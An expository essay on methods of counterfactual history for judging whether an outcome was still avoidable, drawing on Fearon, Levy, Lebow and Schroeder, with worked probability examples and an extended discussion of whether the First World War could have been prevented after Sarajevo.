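# Counterfactual history methods for testing whether an outcome was still avoidable

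## What it means to say an outcome was still avoidable

Counterfactual history is reasoning about what would have happened if some part of the past had been different. Herodotus was already doing this when he argued that the Persians would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not beaten them at sea at Salamis in 480 BCE. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have since taken it up alongside historians, and from the 1990s several of them wrote rules for doing it well. They mostly use it to find causes, but also to judge whether someone could still have prevented a war or other disaster at a given moment, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

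A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some condition been different. The political scientist James Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, borrows a simple example from philosophy: if someone had struck that match, it would have lit. The imagined change (someone strikes the match) is the antecedent, and the result said to follow from it (the match lights) is the consequent. Neither happened. Connecting principles link the two, here that the match was dry, that there was oxygen in the room and that friction heats sulphur enough to ignite it. Anyone who doubts the claim will question these principles, for example by asking whether the match was damp.

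Evidence can bear on a counterfactual even though its antecedent is false by design. Technology's Stories' *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology* gives the example of historians who held that American slavery would have disappeared even without the Civil War. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* presented strong evidence that slavery would have stayed profitable in the South unless the law forbade it, which counts against that claim.

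### Cause, contingency and avoidability

People arguing about the past often confuse three questions: whether X was a cause of the outcome, whether the outcome was contingent, and whether anyone could have avoided it at a particular time.

The usual test for whether X caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without X, but passing this test is not quite enough. Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might have been less infatuated and the history of the West might have run differently. By this test, the gene for her nose could count as a cause of the First World War. Fearon offers two ways to rule it out. One could require that a cause produce its effect with some regularity, and the length of a person's nose does not regularly lead to war. Or one could require that X made this outcome appreciably more likely than the countless others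 that might have followed, and in Cleopatra's day the First World War was all but impossible whatever the length of her nose.

An outcome is contingent if it could have turned out otherwise, whether or not anyone could have brought that about. The historian Geoffrey Parker argues that without some unexpected shifts of wind, the Armada could easily have defeated England in 1588. So far as the wind decided the matter, England's escape was contingent, but no commander on either side could control the wind. The political scientist Jack Levy (2015), who cites Parker's example in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, also warns that an event that could easily have gone the other way may still have made no difference to what came after.

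Avoidability brings in an actor and a date. An outcome was avoidable at a time if some actor then had an available option that would probably have prevented it. In symbols:

A(t) = the largest value of P(E does not happen | actor a takes option o at time t), over all the options o open to a at t

The avoidability of an outcome at a given time is the highest probability of avoiding it that a named actor could have achieved with any option then available.

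An invented case shows how each term affects the answer. A reservoir is filling in a storm. At noon the keeper of the dam can open the spillway, which gives the town below a 0.9 chance of staying dry, or wait, which gives it 0.4. Avoidability for the keeper at noon is 0.9, even if he waits. By six the gate has jammed, and the best remaining option, sandbags, gives 0.3. The mayor can't open the gate, so if the keeper is going to wait, nothing the mayor can do at noon raises the town's chance above 0.4. If regulations forbid the keeper to open the spillway without telephoning the capital, and the lines are down, some people will not count opening it as an option, which lowers his noon figure to 0.4. If "probably" means better than even, the flood was avoidable at noon but not at six, though someone who only wants to know whether anything was worth trying will accept 0.3. And if E is "people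 drown" rather than "the town floods", the mayor becomes the relevant person, because the mayor can order an evacuation.

The formula leaves out how likely the keeper was to open the gate and what he knew, both of which bear on blame. Levy treats moral responsibility as a separate use of counterfactuals, where the question is whether it is reasonable to expect that a leader could have acted differently in the circumstances.

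In real cases, most disputes are about which options were available. The historian Niall Ferguson admits only alternatives that contemporaries demonstrably considered and wrote down. Levy finds this too restrictive, since people do not write everything down and records get lost. Paul Schroeder, another historian, wants to include options that the actors failed to see. Levy would first ask why they failed to see them. If a message went astray in an office that normally worked well, a small change would have restored the option. If leaders passed it over because they thought it unaffordable or politically ruinous, a much larger change would have been needed for them to choose it.

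The Munich crisis of 1938 shows how these terms apply to a real case. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History*, a philosophical paper on historians' methods, discusses Yuen Foong Khong's study of whether Britain could have stood up to Hitler over the Sudetenland. With Neville Chamberlain as the actor, the answer is close to no, because he was too sure of appeasement and had silenced the hawks in his cabinet. Khong therefore considers Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper and Winston Churchill, who all wanted a harder line and could each conceivably have been prime minister by then. He sees three possible results of a harder line: Hitler backs down, German officers overthrow him, or war comes a year early. He concludes that even the last would have been no worse than what happened in 1939. That is a respectable finding, but the outcome being tested has changed from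 "war" to "a war as bad as the one that came". Khong's evidence that Hitler gave way to tough talk is also thin. Hitler denied any plan to annex Czechs when the French premier Édouard Daladier threatened to walk out of the talks, but about five months after entering the Sudetenland, his troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

### From Weber to Fearon

The modern method goes back to an essay that the German sociologist Max Weber published in 1905. The historian Eduard Meyer had considered it idle to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war in 1866. Weber replied that answering this question determines how much causal weight to give that decision among innumerable other factors. "In order to penetrate to the real causal interrelationships," he wrote, "we construct unreal ones." His procedure was to break the situation into components, alter one of them in thought,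 and ask what "would be expected" of the rest according to "empirical rules", meaning generalisations from experience about how people and things behave. He said very little about how to alter the component.

Logicians took a different approach to "if" sentences in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis Investigating Social and Technological Structure* in Technology's Stories. Of their work, later social scientists drew most on Nelson Goodman's 1947 paper on counterfactual conditionals.

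Fearon brought the two lines together for political science in 1991. He started from degrees of freedom, which statisticians calculate as the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. A scholar testing whether one thing caused one war has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, too few to draw a causal inference. Fearon sees only two ways to proceed when experiments are impossible. The scholar can find other actual cases that resemble this one but lack the suspected cause, or imagine this same case without it. General principles and historical facts have to support the imagined case, since there are no frequencies to measure. Even a statistician with hundreds of cases relies on a counterfactual when she reads a regression coefficient as a causal effect. She must assume that if her cases had taken other values on the variable under study, the unmeasured causes would not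 have differed systematically.

There are no data on an option that an actor did not take, so the P in the formula has to be estimated by argument. Fearon says that the counterfactual strategy has no formal criterion for gauging the risk of error. A figure of 0.6 for a real case is therefore a judgement, and the most one can ask is that it be explicit enough for others to challenge.

Historians also differ from philosophers in how they introduce a change into the past. In David Lewis's theory, the best-known philosophical account, a small miracle brings about the supposed change, and what would have had to happen beforehand is not considered. Lewis discusses a case of two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked for help today, Jack, still furious, would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would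 help. On Lewis's standard reading, Jack would refuse. The paper that discusses Khong finds that historians habitually reason in the second way, asking how the change could have come about, and concludes that they are looking for difference makers rather than for causes in the philosophers' sense. Difference makers are the right thing to look for when judging avoidability, because an option that only a miracle could have made possible was not available to anyone.

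### Carr's objection

E. H. Carr, the British historian of Soviet Russia, called counterfactuals "parlour games". He thought they were arbitrary, because nothing dictates the choice of one turning point over another, speculative about what would have followed, and self-serving, because authors build the alternative past that suits their interpretation or politics. Plenty of evidence supports the last charge. Livy argued that Alexander the Great would have lost had he invaded Rome, and some classicists read the passage as a veiled criticism of the great-man theory of history and possibly of Augustus. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) cites scholars who found self-serving counterfactuals common in American research on the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when the theory that Soviet policy was expansionist was in favour and counterfactuals that agreed with it received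 little scrutiny.

The reply is that a historian who explains anything is already using counterfactuals. Saying that x was a cause of y implies that y would probably have been different if x had been different. Levy notes one exception, which is that the claim that x was sufficient for y implies nothing definite about a world without x, because something else might have caused y. Carr himself wrote that the study of history is a study of causes. Lebow points out that Carr also relied on a counterfactual when he insisted that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik revolution, since that claim makes sense only if socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

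This is a good reply to anyone who thinks historians could do without counterfactuals, but it doesn't solve the problem of self-serving ones. A counterfactual left implicit in a narrative is also harder to check than one stated openly.

In *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, Tay Jeong (2025) does not think historians need to spell out every counterfactual, and identifies two situations where doing so is useful. In the first, the contrast is unclear because the event under study prevented another event. Suppose a general resigned on Monday, which prevented his dismissal on Tuesday, and the army then fell apart. His resignation may have mattered little compared with dismissal, but it mattered a great deal compared with his staying in command. A reader may make the first comparison when the second is the proper one, and stating the alternative prevents this mistake. In the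 second situation, two or more antecedents seem to play a similar role, and intuition cannot settle what caused the outcome. Jeong proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests for these cases. The simplest kind would remove each antecedent alone and then both together. If two allies had each promised enough troops to make an invasion possible, neither could have stopped it by backing out alone, but they could have stopped it by both backing out. In the terms of the formula, the actor who could have avoided the war was the coalition.

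### Rules for a good counterfactual

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, proposed the first systematic set of rules, six criteria in all, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Levy's 2015 revision merges some of the criteria and adds others.

| Criterion | Tetlock and Belkin, 1996 | Levy, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify the antecedent and the consequent | Specify the causal path as well, and whether the link is certain or probable |
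| Cotenability | Use connecting principles that fit the antecedent and each other | Keeps it, and wants the principles stated openly |
| Historical consistency | Change as little of the actual past as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule) | Keeps it, for the antecedent only |
| Theoretical consistency | Agree with well-established theoretical laws | Accepts more limited generalisations where there are no laws |
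| Statistical consistency | Agree with well-established statistical generalisations | Puts it under theory and widens it to all empirical evidence |
| Projectability | Use principles that also predict new, unobserved cases | Puts it under theory |
| Historical accuracy | No separate rule | Get the conditions at the point of divergence right |
| Temporal proximity | No separate rule | Keep the consequent close in time to the antecedent |
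| Redirecting counterfactuals | No separate rule | Look for later events that would have returned history to its course |
| Comparison | No separate rule | Test the counterfactual against its rivals |

The rows on theory and statistics cause the most trouble. Levy concedes that international relations has very few established laws, and he lets a scholar combine several modest theories, one for each link of the argument. He also wants counterfactuals used alongside process tracing, which tests rival explanations against evidence about the steps between cause and outcome. Lebow objects that after fifty years of intensive research, political scientists do not agree on what a good theory is, so a rule requiring good theory will either admit nothing or admit whatever the examiner already believes. He has a point, but it applies equally to ordinary explanations of single events, which also rely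 on rough generalisations about how people behave.

### Fogel's railways

Cotenability is the easiest rule in the table to break without noticing. It requires that the antecedent, the connecting principles and the consequent could all be true in the same world. The standard example of breaking it is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the American economic historian Robert Fogel.

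To measure how much the railways had contributed to the American economy by 1890, Fogel imagined the country without them. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* explains that the loss would depend on what people would have used instead, and in a largely flat country the obvious substitute was water. Fogel therefore simulated the canals that Americans would have dug. According to National Review, he found that 76 percent of the farmland of the day lay within forty miles of a waterway, counting canals in use in 1890 and canals already abandoned. Nearly all the rest was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. For that land, he suggested that without railways inventors would probably have developed the internal combustion engine much sooner, and motor vehicles would have replaced horse-drawn wagons decades earlier.

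Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objected to this last step because a country with enough engineering knowledge to build a motor car also has enough to build a railway. Fogel's argument requires America to have that knowledge, so that Iowa farms can have lorries, and also to lack it, so that there are no trains. The antecedent and the connecting principle therefore cannot both be true of the same America.

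Elster's scissors problem is a more general worry that the better our theories are, the fewer counterfactuals they allow. To say whether the engine would have come earlier, Fogel would need a theory of technical change. But a theory good enough for that would presumably also show that the railway had to come when it did, and so would rule out the antecedent.

Fearon thinks that this confuses whether the railway had to appear with what it caused. The first has no direct bearing on the second, just as a flood does its damage whether or not anyone could have stopped the rain. In his view, the proper question is whether removing the railway forces other changes that would themselves have affected economic growth, and a critic has to name those changes. By that standard Elster's first objection succeeds, because it names one, but the scissors problem does not defeat counterfactuals in general.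 Levy adds in a footnote that Fogel's world could still be made consistent, since laws, financial regulation or political pressure might have blocked the railways and left other technologies alone. Anyone who takes this route must then explain why Congress would have blocked locomotives but accepted lorries.

Most of Fogel's case holds without the motor car, because his canal argument covers three-quarters of the farmland and does not need the engine, though the steamboats on those rivers raise a milder version of the same difficulty. Weinryb, in a passage quoted on the nLab wiki, follows Elster in arguing that Fogel should have looked for a branching point. That means going back to about 1830, when Americans began to build railways, and working forward through sixty years without them, which Weinryb rightly calls a huge task.

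Claims about war and peace fail in the same way. The political scientist John Mueller argued that the great powers would have kept the peace after 1945 even without nuclear weapons. He went through the postwar decades as they actually happened, including the Cuban missile crisis, to show that little would have changed. Lebow asks why Khrushchev would have bothered to ship missiles with conventional warheads to Cuba. Without nuclear weapons there would have been no missile crisis, the Cold War would have taken a different course, and nobody can say whether that course would have been more or less dangerous. Anyone who claims that a minister could have prevented a war with a different policy must also explain what else that policy would have changed.

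### What detail costs

A detailed story of how things would have gone is more convincing than a bare assertion, and it is less likely to be true. If a consequent depends on a chain of steps, its probability by that route is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have held. Five links at 0.8 each give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A chain of five links, each with a probability of 0.8, fails about two times in three. For even odds, each link would need a probability of about 0.87. The classicist Victor Davis Hanson's case for the importance of Salamis has three links: without Themistocles the Greeks lose the battle, without that victory they lose the war, and if they lose the war Western culture dies in its infancy. If each link has a probability of 0.8, his claim about the next two and a half thousand years has a probability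 of about 0.51.

Lebow uses a mock counterfactual to show how improbable a long chain of events becomes. In it, Mozart lives to sixty-five, which prevents both world wars and the Holocaust. He invents a new style after classicism, and other artists imitate him. Romanticism loses ground, and nationalism with it, so Austria-Hungary and Germany develop differently. If each step has a probability of 0.5, which is generous, the probability that all of them happen is 0.03 for five steps and less than 0.004 for eight. Lebow says most interesting counterfactuals are statistically no more probable.

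Adding detail to the antecedent also makes it less likely. "Someone other than Chamberlain was prime minister" is likelier than "Churchill was prime minister from March with Eden at the Foreign Office". But the rule of clarity requires some detail, because a vague antecedent cannot be tested. Levy settles for a moderate degree of specificity. Fearon has also proposed a limit on how far ahead counterfactual claims should reach.

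The product gives the chance of escape by one route, while the formula for avoidability includes every route. Suppose an option leads to peace through a five-link chain with a probability of 0.33, and suppose that in half of the cases where the chain breaks, something else keeps the peace anyway. The total is 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.66, so the war was avoidable on the ordinary threshold. Many different histories contain no general war, but very few of them avoid it because the chancellor lost his nerve and the tsar accepted a conference. Declaring an outcome inevitable because one path was improbable is therefore as wrong as treating that path as certain.

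An outcome avoided at one point can also happen later. One argument about the American escalation in Vietnam is that a Vietcong attack on the base at Pleiku in 1965 set it off. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you miss one, another will come along shortly. If he was right, preventing that attack would have given an excellent chance of avoiding escalation that week, but a much poorer chance of avoiding it through the end of the year. The consequent of the counterfactual therefore needs a date, which is easy to leave out. Over a long enough period, almost any outcome judged avoidable can turn out to be one that could only have been postponed.

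## July 1914: undoing an assassination with the smallest change

On 28 June 1914, in Sarajevo, the Bosnian nationalist Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie. The plotters had connections in Serbia, and in late July Austria-Hungary, which had been promised German support, sent Serbia an ultimatum meant to provoke a war. Russia mobilised to protect Serbia, and Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for beating France before the slower Russian army could arrive. By early August most of Europe's great powers were fighting. People have argued ever since that without the murder there would have been no world war. This claim has become a standard example of a good counterfactual because only a small change in events would have saved the archduke, though scholars who accept this still disagree about whether the war was avoidable.

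### The rule and its reasons

Levy explains the minimal-rewrite rule by comparing it to an experiment. To find out what a drug does, a researcher gives it to one of two groups that are otherwise alike. A historian has no second Europe that differs from the real one only in the murder, so she has to imagine one, and any other difference she introduces could also explain what happens next. The rule doesn't limit what changes afterwards, because that is what she is trying to find out.

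Changing a death, an illness, a close election, a battle that nearly went the other way or the weather usually satisfies the rule. Changing political systems or the balance of power between states usually breaks it. Levy cites the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Whatever could have made it democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could credit democracy with the result.

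A small change can still make a bad counterfactual. Lebow objects to Cleopatra's shorter nose as arbitrary because there is no particular reason she should have looked different and no account of how the difference came about. He wants changes that arise from the situation, with some mechanism to produce them. He also thinks several small, realistic changes can be better than a single unrealistic one.

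### How the plot nearly failed

The murder in Sarajevo meets these conditions easily. As Lebow tells it, one of Princip's accomplices attacked the archduke's party on its way to the city hall and missed, and Princip thought he had lost his chance. Later the lead cars took a wrong turn, and the archduke's car stopped near Princip to let them back up. Princip fired twice at point-blank range. To save the archduke, Lebow only has to suppose that officials halted the procession after the first attack, or that the cars kept to their planned route, as royal processions usually do.

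Levy adds to the rule that a rewrite is better when its antecedent was more likely beforehand and the actual event was less likely. He has no doubt that the assassination was more likely to fail than to succeed. He gives no figure, but the first attacker had already missed, and Princip got his chance only because of a wrong turn. Likelihood matters because anyone who imagines an improbable event must also imagine its causes, which would change other things too. Imagining that the cars drove on as planned requires no such additions.

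However, showing that the plot could easily have failed is only half of the argument, because it doesn't make the peace any more likely to have lasted if the archduke had lived. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on that morning he had a 0.8 chance of leaving Sarajevo alive, and that if he did, the peace had a 0.4 chance of lasting ten years. The probability that he lives and the peace lasts is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

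"The assassination failed" also describes several different worlds. Levy lists four:

- There is no attempt at all. Vienna has nothing to avenge, but someone must stop the conspirators in advance, which is a larger rewrite than correcting a wrong turn.
- The first bomb goes off and Princip never fires. Vienna has an attack on its heir to complain of, and the heir is alive to advise on the reply.
- Princip fires and misses. Vienna has two attacks in one day to complain of, though a miss at that range is hard to believe.
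- Princip misses the archduke and kills Sophie. Vienna has a murder to avenge, and the man who might have urged restraint has just lost his wife.

The historian Samuel Williamson has suggested a fifth, in which the victim is Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia. Lebow takes this up in his chapter for Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*. Franz Ferdinand had great influence over military policy and opposed a war with Serbia. He expected Russia to join in, and warned that war with Russia would topple the Romanovs, the Habsburgs or both. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, also opposed war that summer. Because the two men normally disagreed, their agreement would have carried weight with the emperor, Franz Josef. Potiorek, by contrast, belonged to the war party. By killing the archduke, Princip gave Austria-Hungary a reason for war and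 also removed one of the men most likely to argue against it.

Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that compared successful and failed assassination attempts on leaders, treating the outcome of each attempt as a matter of luck. Successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, and failed ones did not. This supports the general idea that a few inches' difference in a bullet's path can matter, but the finding is an average, and Franz Ferdinand was an heir rather than a ruler.

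### Lebow's two-year window

Lebow concludes that the First World War was contingent, and compares it to a house fire that happens only because four things coincide: the owners put a lighted candle on the sill for the holidays, a warped window lets in a draught that blows the curtain into the flame, the smoke alarm's battery is dead, and nobody is at home.

Lebow finds three chains of events that coincided in Europe. German generals feared that Russia's new railways and growing army would soon make it impossible to defeat France and Russia one at a time. Austria-Hungary feared Serbia, which had doubled its territory and population in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. Russia had backed down in 1909 over Austria's annexation of Bosnia, and its leaders were determined not to do so again. Each chain had its own history. Serbia's growth, for instance, goes back to Italy's seizure of Tripoli from the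 Ottoman Empire in 1911. Many Italians had opposed the seizure, which opened the way for the Balkan states to attack the Ottomans. If the German and Austrian fears had arisen even two years apart, Lebow thinks, Austria would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany less willing to encourage Austria.

The trigger also had to make war acceptable to the German public. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, believed that he could not fight without the support of the Social Democrats, the party of the German working class. In February 1913 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had discouraged his Austrian counterpart from attacking Serbia because the German public would not support a war that Austria had provoked. The murder of the Austrian heir and Russia's mobilisation solved that problem, and on 4 August the Social Democrats voted for war credits.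 Lebow doubts that many other incidents would have had the same effect. Without a suitable trigger, he argues, Germany would have had to abandon the Schlieffen Plan by 1916 or 1917 and adopt a defensive strategy, and its leaders would have become more cautious.

How much of a coincidence this was depends on how independent the three chains were. Russia plays a part in all of them. Its railways alarmed Germany, its backing encouraged Serbia, and its own humiliation made it stubborn. Lebow acknowledges that Russia threatened both Germany and Austria-Hungary but argues that their troubles had largely separate causes. The more causes they shared, the less surprising it is that both governments felt desperate in the same summer.

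### Schroeder's question about peace

Paul Schroeder reaches the opposite conclusion by asking a different question. He starts with the long peace before 1914, when no European great powers had fought each other since 1871 and there had been no general war since 1815. He thinks statesmen had to work to maintain this peace, so explaining 1914 requires identifying what they would have had to do to prolong it and why they didn't.

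In his chapter for Goertz and Levy's volume, Schroeder compares Europe to an old car with bad brakes and steering on a steep mountain road without guard rails. A crash is avoidable at first, but it eventually becomes inevitable if the driver ignores the danger and makes none of the many careful moves the road requires. He argues that by 1914 the moves that peace required were still physically possible but had become unthinkable to the men who would have had to make them. As Levy summarises the argument, too many things would have had to change, and they were too hard to change.

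Schroeder distrusts the single small change as a method. He thinks a major counterfactual changes too much for anyone to trace its effects, and a minor one too little to explain anything. For example, Napoleon nearly lost the battle of Marengo in 1800, but Schroeder thinks a defeat would have left Napoleon's rule and the main result of the war of 1798–1801 intact. Napoleon could just as easily have died during that war, and no amount of research would tell us what would have happened then.

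Schroeder's alternative is to look for counterfactuals that are already part of the story. The historian identifies the "what if" questions that the actors asked themselves and those that other historians have built into their explanations, then tests both against the evidence. The usual account of 1914 blames Germany and Austria-Hungary for a reckless gamble, which assumes that they had a safer way to protect their interests. It also assumes that Russia, France and Britain had no practical way to save the peace once the gamble had begun. Schroeder questions the first assumption. Austria-Hungary's allies Italy and Romania were unreliable, and the peace of 1913 had left it without a dependable partner in the Balkans.

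Levy accepts this as a valid form of counterfactual analysis but thinks Schroeder underestimates how much can follow from a small event. Lebow makes one small change and estimates what follows, while Schroeder fixes the result, a lasting peace, and estimates how much change it would have required. Both could be right if the archduke's survival would have kept the peace for several years but only a different kind of diplomacy would have kept it for decades. Schroeder readily accepts that chance played a large part in the events leading to the July crisis.

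Lebow and Schroeder disagree about whether the danger would have passed by itself. Lebow argues that a few quiet years would have changed the military balance enough to make war less likely, while Schroeder argues that a peace nobody was maintaining would not have lasted. German chancellors had rejected their generals' calls for war in 1905 and 1912, and they supported diplomatic settlements of Balkan crises in 1912 and 1913. This counts against Schroeder's word "unthinkable", because Berlin had done much of what peace required only a year before. But his description of Austria-Hungary's position suggests the reply that each of these settlements had left Vienna weaker and less willing to accept another.

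### Which options were open in July

Even if Lebow is right, his counterfactual shows that war was avoidable on 28 June, when an official in Sarajevo could have called off the drive without knowing what depended on it. It doesn't show whether war was still avoidable on 23 July, when the archduke was dead and Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum. By then, that depended on what the governments could still do, and so on which options count.

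Ferguson would count only the alternatives that contemporaries wrote down, and Schroeder would add those they overlooked. The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen are stricter than both, requiring options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated". They proposed this standard for studying critical junctures, short periods in which choices have unusually lasting effects.

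The July crisis offers good test cases for these rules, and Levy discusses several in his chapter of Goertz and Levy's volume. One is the "Halt in Belgrade" plan, under which Austrian troops would have occupied the Serbian capital and stopped there while the powers negotiated. Leaders discussed it at the time, so it passes Ferguson's rule. It is harder to say whether it was narrowly defeated. The plan needed strong German pressure on Vienna, which did not come. Austria's hasty declaration of war and Russia's partial mobilisation on 29 July also undercut it.

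Another candidate is an early and explicit British warning to Germany. Levy thinks Germany would not have supported Austria as it did if it had not expected Britain to stay neutral at first, so a warning might have kept the peace. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, could have given one, but it would have done him serious political harm at home and presented him with a strategic dilemma. Under Levy's test, an option that leaders pass over because it would harm them politically is not a minimal rewrite. Lebow notes that German historians doubt a warning would have worked in any case.

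A quick Austrian strike on Serbia, before the other powers had time to react, might also have kept the war local. But Austria's cumbersome mobilisation plans and the politics of its dual monarchy ruled out immediate action. To make a quick strike possible, a historian has to imagine a reformed army and perhaps a different constitution, a much larger change than redirecting the archduke's car.

Game theory offers a more formal version of Levy's test. A game-theoretic model specifies what each player would do after every possible move, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. A move that the player had good reason to reject lies off the equilibrium path, and Levy would not count it as a minimal rewrite. But many games have several equilibria, and he does count a switch from one to another, because the players could have settled on either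 without anyone acting against their own interests. Whether the Halt in Belgrade plan was an available option therefore depends on whether Austria could have stopped, Russia waited and Germany pressed for talks without any of them having reason to break the arrangement.

Lebow points out that Ferguson's rule excludes accidents, impulses and oversights, so it would forbid imagining that the archduke's car stayed on its route, because nobody weighed that choice. Ferguson also breaks the rule himself. In *The Pity of War* he argues that a more heavily armed Germany might have felt secure enough to avoid the war, relying on General Erich Ludendorff's 1913 proposal to add 300,000 men to the army. According to Lebow, the chancellor never seriously considered the full plan, and Ferguson himself calls the increase politically impossible. Lebow also asks how France and Russia would have responded,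 since increases half as large by each of them would have cancelled out Germany's.

Ferguson's best-known counterfactual, that Britain should have stayed out of the war, is much easier to defend as an option, because British ministers seriously considered neutrality. His account of what would have followed is weaker. He thinks a German victory might have produced something like today's European Union. Lebow replies that this requires Russia to lose as well as France, Germany to treat its neighbours generously, those neighbours to accept its leadership, and German politics to become liberal. A counterfactual can therefore start from an option that meets every rule about availability and still reach a fanciful outcome.

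Schroeder's broader rule seems the most useful for judging avoidability, as long as one also asks, as Levy does, why the actors missed the option. The narrower rules are easier to check against documents, but they treat an option that a government failed to imagine as if it didn't exist. If nobody in Vienna thought of a workable compromise that any of them could have proposed, the war was still avoidable in the sense that matters to someone trying to prevent the next one. But if they missed it because their whole idea of a great power excluded it, the compromise was hardly available, which is close to Schroeder's own reason for calling the war unavoidable.

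### Missing one streetcar

McGeorge Bundy said that Pleikus are like streetcars, meaning that another would come along, and the same applies to Sarajevo. If Princip had missed, some other crisis might have started the same war. Levy calls such a later event a redirecting counterfactual.

Another pretext for war may come from outside, as another Vietcong attack would have, or a government that wants war may arrange one. In Vietnam the two were hard to tell apart. Bundy had urged President Johnson to begin sustained bombing after Pleiku, and he later acknowledged that he could count on further attacks to supply a pretext whenever he needed one. Lebow, who recounts this in Goertz and Levy's volume, replies that pretexts do not always come so regularly. They may be rare or unsuitable, and the conditions that made a government want war may change while it waits for one.

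Levy thinks Germany would probably have found another occasion for war rather than wait. He finds Lebow's picture of a cautious Germany in 1917 convincing, but he thinks the German generals would have found it convincing too, and so would never have let it come about. As Russia grew stronger, the generals would have had more reason to fight before it was too late.

William Thompson, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume, reaches a milder version of this conclusion from statistics. He counted long-running rivalries between states in Europe and among the major powers, and the military disputes within them. Between 1874–1893 and 1894–1913, the number of rivalries rose from 22 to 25 and the number of disputes from 29 to 56. He also built an index that combines disputes, the division into alliances, Britain's relative decline and the size of the leading European army. It stayed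 at roughly 0.25 to 0.30 for most of the nineteenth century and reached 0.67 in 1910–13. Thompson claims only that without Sarajevo something else might have led to a world war. An index like this shows that Europe was becoming more dangerous, but we cannot use it to determine whether a different incident would have brought in the German Social Democrats.

How much it matters to miss one streetcar depends on how long the line keeps running. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose crises arise at random at an average rate of 0.5 a year, and each has a 0.3 chance of bringing general war. Crises that bring war then arise at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that none occurs in T years is exp(−0.15T), so

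P(war within T years) = 1 − exp(−0.15T)

The chance of war rises the longer the danger lasts, from about 36 percent over three years to about 78 percent over ten. If the danger had ended in 1917, the archduke's survival would have made peace more likely than war. If it had lasted until 1924, his survival would probably only have delayed the war. Undoing one trigger therefore matters mainly when the dangerous period is short.

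The rate of 0.5 crises a year is close to the record, since Levy names four in nine years (1905, 1908, 1911 and 1912–13). The 0.3 chance that a crisis leads to general war looks high for those years, because at that rate all four would have passed without a general war only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). But Levy and Lebow agree that German fears were growing, so the chance per crisis may well have been higher by 1914.

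It might also have kept rising, as Levy argues. Suppose the chance that a crisis brings war climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over the three years, as German leaders see their opportunity slipping away. With an average of 0.6, the chance of war within three years is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 0.6 × 3), or about 59 percent. War is then more likely than not, even before allowing for any crisis that Berlin might have manufactured. Whether the murder made a lasting difference depends heavily on what German leaders would have done between 1915 and 1917. Their earlier refusals to fight support Lebow's view, and their growing fear of Russia supports Levy's. Levy would begin by asking whether the other conditions behind the decision for war in 1914 would have lasted, or recurred, over the next two or three years.

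### How far a small change spreads

A more general objection is that the effects of even a small change soon become impossible to trace. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting or pressing one spring shifts the others. Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, a post on a blog about the philosophy of palaeontology, discusses the problem using *Darwin Deleted*, in which the historian Peter Bowler imagines the nineteenth century without Charles Darwin. The historian of science Robert Richards replied that removing such an important cause from a web of interacting events must have unpredictable effects, so nobody can say what science would have looked like.

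Zhao argues that the minimal-rewrite rule helps historians avoid the cases where this objection is strongest. She relies on the idea of a modular system, where each cause has only one effect, so you can change one thing, leave the rest alone and attribute any difference to the change. For practical purposes, touching a hot stove, for example, only burns your hand. Changing a cause shows much less when it has several effects that also influence one another. Critics of counterfactual history in effect assume that the whole past is like this, whereas Zhao thinks some parts are more modular than others.

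Zhao next connects modularity with the size of the rewrite. Some outcomes are hard to undo because a long series of earlier events made them likely and closed off the alternatives. Her example is sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, whose size resulted from their body shape, egg-laying habits, pressure from predators and other developments in a particular order. Imagining small sauropods would mean altering much of that history. Outcomes that need a large rewrite therefore tend to belong to tightly connected systems, so a historian who avoids large rewrites will tend to avoid those systems. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case, not as a proof.

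The argument explains why historians do better changing a wrong turn than imagining a democratic Russia. It helps less in 1914 than it may seem to, because it concerns only how the antecedent is connected to what came before. Historians can undo Princip's success without changing the years leading up to it. But the July crisis followed, and Levy describes the Europe of 1914 as so interdependent that small changes could have enormous and unpredictable effects. An event can therefore be easy to undo and still have consequences that nobody can trace. The rule about keeping the consequent close in time to the antecedent has to address that problem.

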